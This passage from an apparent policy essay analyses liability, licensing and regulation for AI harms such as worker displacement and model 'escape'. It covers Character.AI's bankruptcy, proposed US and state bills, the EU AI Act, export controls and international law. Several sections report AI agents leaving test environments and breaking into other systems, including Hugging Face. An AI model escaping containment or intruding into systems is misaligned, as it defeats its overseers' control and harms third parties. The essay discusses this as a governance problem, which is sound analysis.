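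That incentive is too small on his own figures. A court that weighed costs against benefits would require the $200 million programme, which gives complete protection, because the last $150 million prevents $800 million in expected harm. The company would compare that $200 million with $60 million for the cheapest programme and its risk of bankruptcy, and would choose the cheapest. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability in this example only if courts require less care than they should. The company would need about $30 billion in assets before it paid for the $200 million programme under negligence, and $37.5 billion under strict liability.

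The largest developers have more than that, but they could also cause more harm. Reputation, pride and fear of prison may make managers more careful than expected losses alone would. Still, a company with a 1% chance of losing $5 billion will not spend more than $50 million to avoid the loss, whichever rule the courts apply.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

People who sue an AI developer may find little money to collect, as the case of Character.AI shows. Its app lets people chat with invented characters, and several families sued the company after their teenage children killed or harmed themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that Google and Character.AI had agreed in principle to settle. Google had rehired Character.AI's founders, and it could afford to pay even if the smaller company could not.

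The AI developer Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company's finances suggest that lawsuits did not ruin it.

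Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's statement to the court. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, or about $7 million a month, but its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August it was losing $8–9 million a month. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) found that the company partly blamed legal costs in its filings, but that the business they described could not have lasted even without those costs.

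The case is better evidence about what happens to claims when a developer fails. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer could take over the models on those terms without the company's legal debts, and people with earlier claims would generally have to share what remained of the sale money.

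Character.ai may not have much money to pay claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) put the winning bid for its app, brand and AI models at over $32 million, of which only $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to the company's intellectual property. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. State officials wanted any sale to protect children and users' privacy, and the court had scheduled a sale hearing for 3 and 4 December.

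The active platform was only four years old when its owner went bankrupt. A person who discovered in 2050 that AI had gradually harmed her would probably find that many of today's developers had closed, merged or sold their models.

### Reasons not to look

Liability can also discourage a developer from learning about its own products. A company that tests a model thoroughly can present the tests as evidence of care, but the same records may help a victim prove what caused an injury. They may also show that managers knew of the danger, which exposes the company to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan points out that makers of toxic substances have long faced the temptation to avoid testing. He thinks it may be stronger for AI developers, because regulators do less to make them test their products and disclose the results. He does not think strict liability would remove it, because evidence that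 a model can cause harm would cost the company even more if victims no longer had to prove carelessness.

However, a company that will have to pay for harm in any case gains by discovering a danger early enough to prevent it. Plaintiffs also uncover information that companies would rather keep private. Raine's family alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to release a model before Google did. Negligence encourages plaintiffs to search for such information more than strict liability does, because they need to learn how the company made its decisions.

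For slow harm, the loss of voluntary research may matter more. Since February 2025 Anthropic has published an *Economic Index*, which uses conversations with Claude to study which work tasks people give to AI. Researchers need such figures to detect whether AI is displacing workers. If courts began to award damages for displacement, Anthropic would have good legal reason to stop publishing the index, because plaintiffs could use every edition as evidence.

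### When regulation works better

The economist Steven Shavell gave a general account of these difficulties in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared the two methods on four points:

- whether companies or officials know more about the risk and the cost of reducing it;
- whether companies could pay for all the harm they might cause;
- whether victims would be likely to sue;
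- how much each method costs to run.

Liability works well when companies know more than officials about the risks. It also costs less to run when accidents are rare, because courts act only after one happens. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for all the harm they cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell argues that a company might escape mainly because each victim lost too little to sue, the harm took a long time to appear, or the harm is hard to trace to the company.

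Liability suits escape on some of these points but not others. Developers know more about their agents than anyone else does, though OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice what theirs had done. A victim like Hugging Face has lost enough to sue and can often find out whom to blame, but the damage from a very large disaster would exceed any developer's assets.

Displacement does badly on all four. Developers may know less about it than a statistics office does, especially if customers run downloaded models. Suppose AI reduces the pay of 30 million workers by an average of $300 a year. Together they lose $9 billion a year, but nobody will hire a lawyer to prove how much of the loss was due to AI and recover $300. Combining the claims would reduce legal fees, but experts would have to separate the effects on thousands of occupations. The expense of running such cases could use up much of the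 money, as it did in asbestos litigation.

Delay weakens deterrence even when a claim would eventually succeed. If a company expects to owe $1 billion in 30 years and can earn 8% a year on its investments, it needs to set aside only about $100 million now. If it also thinks it has a 50% chance of going out of business before then, its expected cost falls to about $50 million in today's money, a twentieth of the harm.

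Shavell thought that using both methods was often best. His conditions explain why liability could be a sensible response to escape but a poor one to displacement, even though the same companies are involved in both.

### Four possible repairs

Lawyers have dealt with several of these obstacles before. Market-share liability, which California's highest court adopted for the drug DES in 1980, would suit worker displacement in one respect, because the harm comes from all developers' combined sales and nobody needs to know whose model replaced which worker. But a court would have to choose how to measure market share. Mozilla estimated that open models' share of tokens was five times their share of revenue, so their developers' share of the damages could vary fivefold depending on the measure. The court would also need a legally recognised injury before it could divide any damages.

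Joint and several liability protects victims when some of the responsible companies have no money. If three developers caused a $3 billion loss and two went bankrupt, the third would owe all of it. The threat might lead rich companies to supervise poorer ones they work with, as Google could have done with Character.AI. But if the rule were applied to displacement, it would make one solvent developer pay for a change that thousands of firms had contributed to. Large companies might respond by leaving risky work to small ones with little to lose.

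Nuclear law goes further and directs every claim to one party, the plant's operator. Under international conventions from the 1960s, the operator is liable even if it was not at fault, and people injured in an accident generally cannot sue the company that built the reactor. Victims don't have to work out whether a valve, a design or a technician failed. Operators must carry insurance or other financial security, and the law usually limits what they owe. In the United States, all reactor owners must also contribute after a serious accident at any one reactor, which makes about $16 billion available.

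A similar rule for AI could make the developer the party to sue. This would work reasonably well for escape, and would prevent the developer and its customers from blaming each other. But nuclear law makes the operator liable because the operator controls the plant from day to day. By the same reasoning, the party to sue over displacement would be the insurance company that dismissed the adjuster, and there would be thousands of such companies. If legislators chose the developer anyway, the insurer could replace as many people as it liked without having to pay damages.

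Compulsory insurance, which Weil supports, would help when a company can't pay the damages it owes. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents would charge careless developers more, and might inspect them before agreeing to cover them. But insurers have been moving to exclude AI from their coverage. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

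Insurers can cope with a very large loss at one company. They worry more that one faulty model could cause losses at ten thousand policyholders on the same day, because insurance works by collecting from many customers to pay the few who have accidents. Governments could provide some of the cover, as they have for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Liability insurance would still be a poor fit for job displacement, because it covers accidents for which the policyholder is legally responsible. A company that sells software to replace staff expects them to lose their jobs and currently owes them nothing.

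These arrangements all help with later steps in the lawsuit, such as proving causation or paying damages. The adjuster's claim would still lack an injury and a duty, which realistically only a legislature could create.

### What legislators would count as harm

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, has drafted a strict liability law for American states to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would apply to developers that had used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run. Every such developer that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable for catastrophic harm, even if the model had acted unexpectedly. Developers could not use contracts to shift this liability to their customers. Operators would not be liable under the act, though they could still face claims under other laws. A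 developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the next five years.

The bill counts some cumulative harm. A catastrophe can be 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries from one developer's models over any 12 months, even if no single disaster caused them. It can also be more than $1 billion in property damage over the same period, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. But if a developer's models caused 99 deaths a year for ten years, spread evenly, it would owe nothing under the bill for the 990 deaths. Six developers whose models each caused 99 deaths in the same year would also owe nothing.

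The definition does not include lost wages or influence. It mentions "economic stability" only to describe assets whose disruption would be debilitating. Displacement would make many of those assets run more smoothly, at least at first.

In 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a broader law, the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue developers based on product liability. Its definition of harm covers financial, psychological and physical injury, so the adjuster might be able to show a harm that the law covers. She would then have to show that the product or its warnings were defective, and a model that did her job well is not defective in any ordinary sense.

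The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, deals more carefully with proof and delay. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on sale, but the limit rises to 25 years for physical injuries that are slow to appear, such as an illness that takes fifteen years to develop.

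The Directive defines damage more narrowly. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost or corrupted data, but not property or data that people use only for work. According to its introductory text, purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. National laws may still allow claims for those harms, but claimants would not get the Directive's help with evidence.

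| | Must the victim prove fault or a defect? | Main kinds of harm | Would slow, cumulative loss count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's bill | No | Mass death or injury, infrastructure failure, property damage over $1 billion | Deaths, injuries and property damage, if enough occur within 12 months |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes | Physical, psychological and financial injury, property damage | Possibly an individual's financial loss, but not lost influence |
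| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, with help from presumptions | Death, personal injury, damage to private property and data | Slow physical injury for up to 25 years, but not purely economic loss |

All three would strengthen claims over escape and over some of the separate failures that make up accumulation, but none would let anyone recover damages for the combined weakening of a society or for a decline in people's influence over it. The Senate bill that counts a "significant erosion" of labour markets as an AI incident comes closer to describing displacement, but that classification does not entitle anyone to damages.

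A less prominent provision of the Future of Life Institute's bill is the most promising for slow harm. It lets a state's attorney general seek civil penalties and ask a court to order a developer to change its conduct. An attorney general can act for 30 million people who have each lost too little to sue, and does not need to have been personally injured. Under the bill as drafted, however, the attorney general would still have to wait for a catastrophe. A legislature could instead allow action on a measured decline, such as a fall in labour's share of national income, but judges have no established way to decide how large a fall is unlawful or how much of it a developer must reverse. The legislature would have to set those limits itself, and it would then have little reason to wait for the harm before enforcing them.

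## Whether licensing can give the threat an owner

A legislature that set a limit on displacement could enforce it in advance by requiring a licence, which an authority could refuse or withdraw. The usual comparison is drug approval, but it has not given antibiotic resistance an owner, even though every antibiotic that a doctor prescribes is licensed. Regulators assess whether a drug is safe and effective for the patient who takes it, whereas resistance comes from everyone's combined use.

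### What a licence adds to liability

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors elsewhere were giving to pregnant women for nausea. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children around the world but only a small number in the United States, where it had not gone on sale.

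Kelsey was able to prevent most of the injuries in America because the law had given her agency the job of judging drugs and the power to refuse them. Lawsuits could have compensated families only afterwards. The company also had to produce the evidence, so gaps in its knowledge counted against it, whereas liability can discourage testing.

An authority with similar powers over AI would be fairly well suited to dealing with escape. It could require tests, order developers to search their records, and withdraw permission after a serious failure. But a test before release only shows what one model does, and a model that passes could still contribute to displacement.

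Licensing also does harm when it delays useful products, but few people notice that harm, whereas an official who approves a dangerous product can expect blame. If an authority imposed a six-month delay on a model that finds software flaws, some hospitals might suffer attacks that the model could have prevented, and nobody would connect those attacks with the authority.

### Licensing a model, a company or a use

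| What needs the licence | Familiar example | What the authority could see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | A new medicine | What the model can do before release | How much work it takes over afterwards |
| A company | A bank | All of a developer's models, and how much customers use them on its servers | Other developers' models and downloaded copies |
| A use | Carrying airline passengers | How far each operator in one field relies on AI | Trends that cross several fields |

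*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues for regulating companies rather than individual models. Developers change their models almost weekly, and a rule that defines "frontier" by a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer at the frontier. Some thresholds also missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to a later stage of training that rule-makers had not anticipated. Oversight of a company also covers models it uses only internally. This matters for escape because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

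Ball also lists tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility. One is giving the government and the public information on how people use its models, for economic and labour-market analysis. A company licence that required this would provide some of the best available evidence of displacement, but it would not cover work done by downloaded models.

The evidence would not be enough if the authority still judged each application separately. Suppose it reviews 40 new models over ten years, and each would reduce the share of office decisions that people make by half a percentage point. No single application seems worth refusing, so the authority could follow its rule correctly every time and the share would still fall by 20 points.

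Pollution licensing can account for harm that many companies cause together. Under the US Clean Air Act, a company that wants to build a large factory generally has to show that its emissions, added to everybody else's, will not push local air pollution past a national limit. Officials can refuse the fortieth factory even if it is no dirtier than the first. This requires a limit and a way to measure the total, and neither exists for the displacement of people by AI.

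Rules on use have worked against one slow threat, antibiotic resistance. Since 2011 an independent Dutch institute has compared each livestock farm's antibiotic use with a benchmark for that kind of farm, and farms that use too much have to cut back. Dutch sales of antibiotics for farm animals fell by more than 70% between 2009 and 2022, though national targets and government pressure also contributed. Nobody had to prove that a manufacturer was at fault or that a particular farm had caused an infection.

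A body that compared how much large employers and public agencies relied on AI would have a harder job than one that tracked antibiotic use. Doses of antibiotic are easy to count, but AI decisions would also have to be weighted by importance, because refusing somebody's pension matters far more than reordering printer paper.

### What Washington can stop

No American or EU rule in force at the start of December 2026 formally requires developers in general to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. Existing measures differ in how close they come to such a requirement.

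| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can officials stop a model? | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order and export controls | In force, with the framework unpublished | In practice, yes | Hacking |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | No | Hacking, biological and chemical threats |
| Senate draft | No text published by mid-September | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Catastrophic risks |
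| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted, with Illinois's audits starting in 2028 | No | Mass death or injury, very large property damage |
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, once the model is on the market | Systemic risks, including risks to society |

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directing officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test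 of their ability to attack computers. A model that could run an insurer's whole claims department but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that, because the framework is voluntary, gaps could open if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short to find the risks. By then the government had already shown that it could compel a developer to act. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5, the version open to the public, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic had to withdraw both models from public access and restored them on 1 July.

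Two weeks after the Commerce Department acted, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licence, though none of them created one individually. The government sets the standards, decides who gets early access and influences when the public can use a model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

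Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) released a coalition letter asking the president to publish it. In October the legal site Lawfare published a further analysis of the de facto licensing system, Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions*. It asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether participating developers may share models with foreign governments. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the resulting system the worst kind of licensing, because officials act arbitrarily and after the fact.

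Conner is right that this works like licensing for the companies affected, since a developer that has seen a rival lose its best model will treat a government request as an order. But it only partly gives the threat an owner, because the government can stop a model but has accepted no public duty to look for particular dangers or to act on those it finds. So far it has mainly been interested in hacking, which is relevant to escape but has almost no bearing on displacement.

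The White House Accord of September has a broader list of tasks but no means of enforcing them. Companies that sign it promise internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

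On 3 December the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of these measures concerns displacement. The controls are meant to ensure that models, in the White House's words, "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

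The Senate draft would come closest to a true licence. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks, led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Cruz said his concern was biological and nuclear threats.

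The draft would also override state AI laws. A separate House draft from June would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Congress might therefore give one part of the threat a stronger owner while removing a weaker owner from another part, and it is unclear whether that would improve ownership of the threat as a whole.

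### State laws and the single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest that CalMatters publishes, but they do not need the state's permission to release a model.

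The law's definition of a catastrophe therefore determines what the companies have to look for. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". A committee analysis by the California Assembly gives the same wording. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the model must also do something on a short list, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

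Escape can meet this definition. If an agent broke out of a test and shut down a hospital network, killing 60 patients, the harm would qualify. Accumulation mostly cannot meet it: if ten unrelated failures each killed 40 people, 400 people would die, but none of the failures would count as a catastrophe under the law. Displacement meets no part of the definition, since it involves no incident and need not kill anyone or damage any property.

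An earlier version of the bill had broader wording, covering harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A prosecutor might have argued that a series of related failures was one course of conduct. But it still required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a dangerous capability, so it would not have covered displacement either.

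The Office of Emergency Services may still help with accumulation. From 2027 it must publish a yearly report that combines the critical safety incidents companies have reported to it, without naming the companies. Few other laws require a public body to look at AI failures together. But the office can only describe what is reported to it, and the reporting rules mostly cover deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk.

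New York and Illinois have passed laws that are very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), so they probably have much the same blind spot. Illinois goes further by requiring developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on equipment, the bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

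### Europe's wider definition

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's significant effect on the EU market, due either to its reach or to foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. Because this definition does not require a single incident or a minimum number of deaths, it comes much closer to covering gradual loss of control. One could argue that a model used by half of Europe's insurers has enough reach to qualify.

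By definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, so the chapter on systemic risk would not apply to the cheaper models that could do much of the displacing.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Developers that follow it must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which describes escape. Developers must also consider other possible systemic risks, and the code's examples include threats to economic security and the concentration of power. A developer could therefore include displacement in its assessment, but the developer first decides whether the danger is serious enough to pursue.

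Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have to notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk but don't have to wait for approval. The Commission can therefore withdraw a model, as a licensing authority could, but can't refuse one at the start.

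The Commission will probably first use these powers in cases of escape. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month, over agents that had left test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act would not apply to a model until it was on sale, even though its developer understands it least in the months before then.

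Recalling one model would do little to reduce displacement, because its customers could switch suppliers. The Commission would need to act against the whole group of models at once, but the Act provides for decisions about particular models and their providers.

### Safety measures in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Some proposals offer developers protection from liability if they accept oversight. Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that met a high standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and people could not sue a certified developer in tort when a customer misused its models. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards to stop them from attracting developers by lowering standards.

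Illinois lawmakers considered asking less of developers in exchange for legal protection. SB 3444 would protect a developer from claims over "critical harms" if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Such harms include 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and OpenAI supported it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

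Under SB 3444, a developer that was merely careless would owe nothing for a hundred deaths, and publishing reports is a small obligation in return for that protection. Ball asks for outside certification and protects developers only from claims about misuse, so people hurt when a model acted on its own could still sue. His version seems clearly better for cases where a model escapes control, although victims of misuse would lose their claims against the party most able to pay.

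Neither proposal is mainly about slow harm, and Ball says his main concern is physical injury and lost property. Developers currently owe nothing for displacement, so they would gain nothing from protection against such claims. But a certificate can combine several duties. Suppose protection from misuse claims would save a developer an expected $50 million a year, and certification costs $10 million. The developer would still join if the certificate also required it to spend $5 million on reporting how many jobs and decisions its models had taken over. The government would have to make every certifying body require this reporting, or developers would choose one that didn't.

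### Depending on the companies

Regulators would have to get much of their information from developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts this and defends California's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check the companies' claims. The checking is the weak part of this approach because, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), California would have to rely on news stories, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce its law.

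A regulator can depend too heavily on the companies it licenses. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A government can reduce this dependence by hiring its own experts, but AI companies want them too. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Experts also move into government, and another of the writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services.

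This objection is weaker for displacement, because statistics offices, tax authorities and employers hold most of the evidence about jobs and decisions. A regulator can count an insurer's employees without understanding a model's internal workings.

A licence may also protect the largest companies from competition. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is about 0.02% of what Alphabet spent on capital equipment in 2025, but a fifth of the funds of a new company that has raised $100 million. Legislators can exempt small developers, as most existing laws do. This does little harm where the danger comes from frontier abilities, but where the danger is displacement, it would exempt many of the cheap models that can do office work.

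Conner worries more about the power licensing gives a president. He imagines an administration that gives only one political party early access to a new model, or that approves a favoured company's model while holding up its competitor's. This danger bears directly on gradual loss of control, because officials with that much influence over the leading models would depend less on citizens' consent. Conner still wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but he would require disclosure and access to the courts, and possibly let Congress overrule the decision. These safeguards would make licensing slower but much safer.

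Licences for developers don't cover operators, whose decisions contribute most to displacement. An authority could require developers to collect figures from their large customers, but customers could avoid this by downloading a model. It would be better to use the licences that many operators already hold. Banks, insurers, hospitals and airlines all answer to supervisors who can inspect them and, in serious cases, close them. Without waiting for a new AI authority, a bank supervisor could ask how many loan decisions people still review. But its current mandate is to protect depositors and borrowers, so it would need a new one before it could object that a sound, fair bank had left people too little influence.

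### Developers in other countries

A country can refuse to license a foreign developer, but its citizens may download the model anyway. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on release could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only at certain chokepoints.

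American law makes licensing harder still. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Courts might also treat a model's weights as speech protected by the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers that question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

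International law offers another way to give the threat an owner, because governments have duties about harm that starts on their territory. The classic case concerned a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington state. In 1941 a tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious and clearly proven injury by fumes in another state. It ordered controls on the smelter as well as compensation.

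In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on preventing cross-border harm. Under these articles, a state should require prior authorisation for hazardous activities on its territory, assess the risk and notify the countries that might be harmed. The duty is one of diligence, so a government that regulates carefully does not breach it merely because an accident happens. Applied to AI, the articles would amount to an international duty to license developers whose work is hazardous.

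The articles would cover only part of the threat. They concern harm that crosses a border through physical consequences, and the commission's commentary excludes harm from a state's monetary or socio-economic policies. They might cover an agent that escaped from a laboratory in one country and disabled a power station in another, but they would not cover displacement, because Chinese models take over office work in Ohio when companies there choose to install them.

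In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that states must use diligence in regulating private emitters, and that a state can be responsible for its own part in cumulative harm even though many others contributed. This weakens the argument that nobody is responsible for harm that many cause together, at least among governments. But the opinion was not binding, and it concerned damage to the climate, which scientists can measure and partly attribute. A government that wanted to sue the United States or China there would also usually need that country's consent, because neither accepts the court's general jurisdiction.

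A treaty could cover more. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) links to a report that Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. For displacement, though, the country where people use a model already has most of the legal authority it needs. It cannot order Alibaba to change Qwen, but it can limit how much its own banks and ministries hand over to any model, wherever the developer is based. Fear of falling behind countries that set no limit may deter it.

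### Who is watching the trend

Britain is a good place to look for a public body in charge of the whole trend, because its government publishes lists of national dangers and separates slow ones from emergencies. The *National Risk Register* of 2023 treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that wears away the economy, the community or the way of life, which is close to a creeping crisis. Its examples of possible harms were more disinformation and, if Britain handled the technology badly, a less competitive economy. The second concern is almost the opposite of a concern about displacement, since a country may become more competitive by replacing people faster.

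In July 2025 the British government published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* of 26 long-term risks, including AI and antimicrobial resistance. Listing a risk encourages officials to plan for it but gives nobody the power to stop it. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models but cannot order a developer to withdraw one. In January 2026 ministers announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effects on jobs. The unit comes closer to tracking displacement than anything in the risk documents, though people can lose influence over culture and government without losing their jobs. Both bodies are part of a government that is trying to get more firms to use AI.

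Germany plans an AI security institute, but its mandate is unsettled. The research group LawAI says the decision to create it seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, although one official has since suggested a broader role. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The last could include gradual loss of control if the report's authors read it broadly. The task force had only 120 days for its work. The Straits Times reported that Trump has also considered a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not name its members.

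Other American officials have looked at jobs. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research hub at the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on the labour market. That November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies report to the department any layoffs due to AI. Neither measure would give the department power to slow the trend.

No government appears to have given a single body both the duty to track people's loss of influence across the economy, culture and the state and the power to act on it. Such a body would need data from public agencies as well as companies, because tax offices, courts and police forces are among those whose reliance on AI matters most. It would also need enough independence to refuse a licence to the government that created it.
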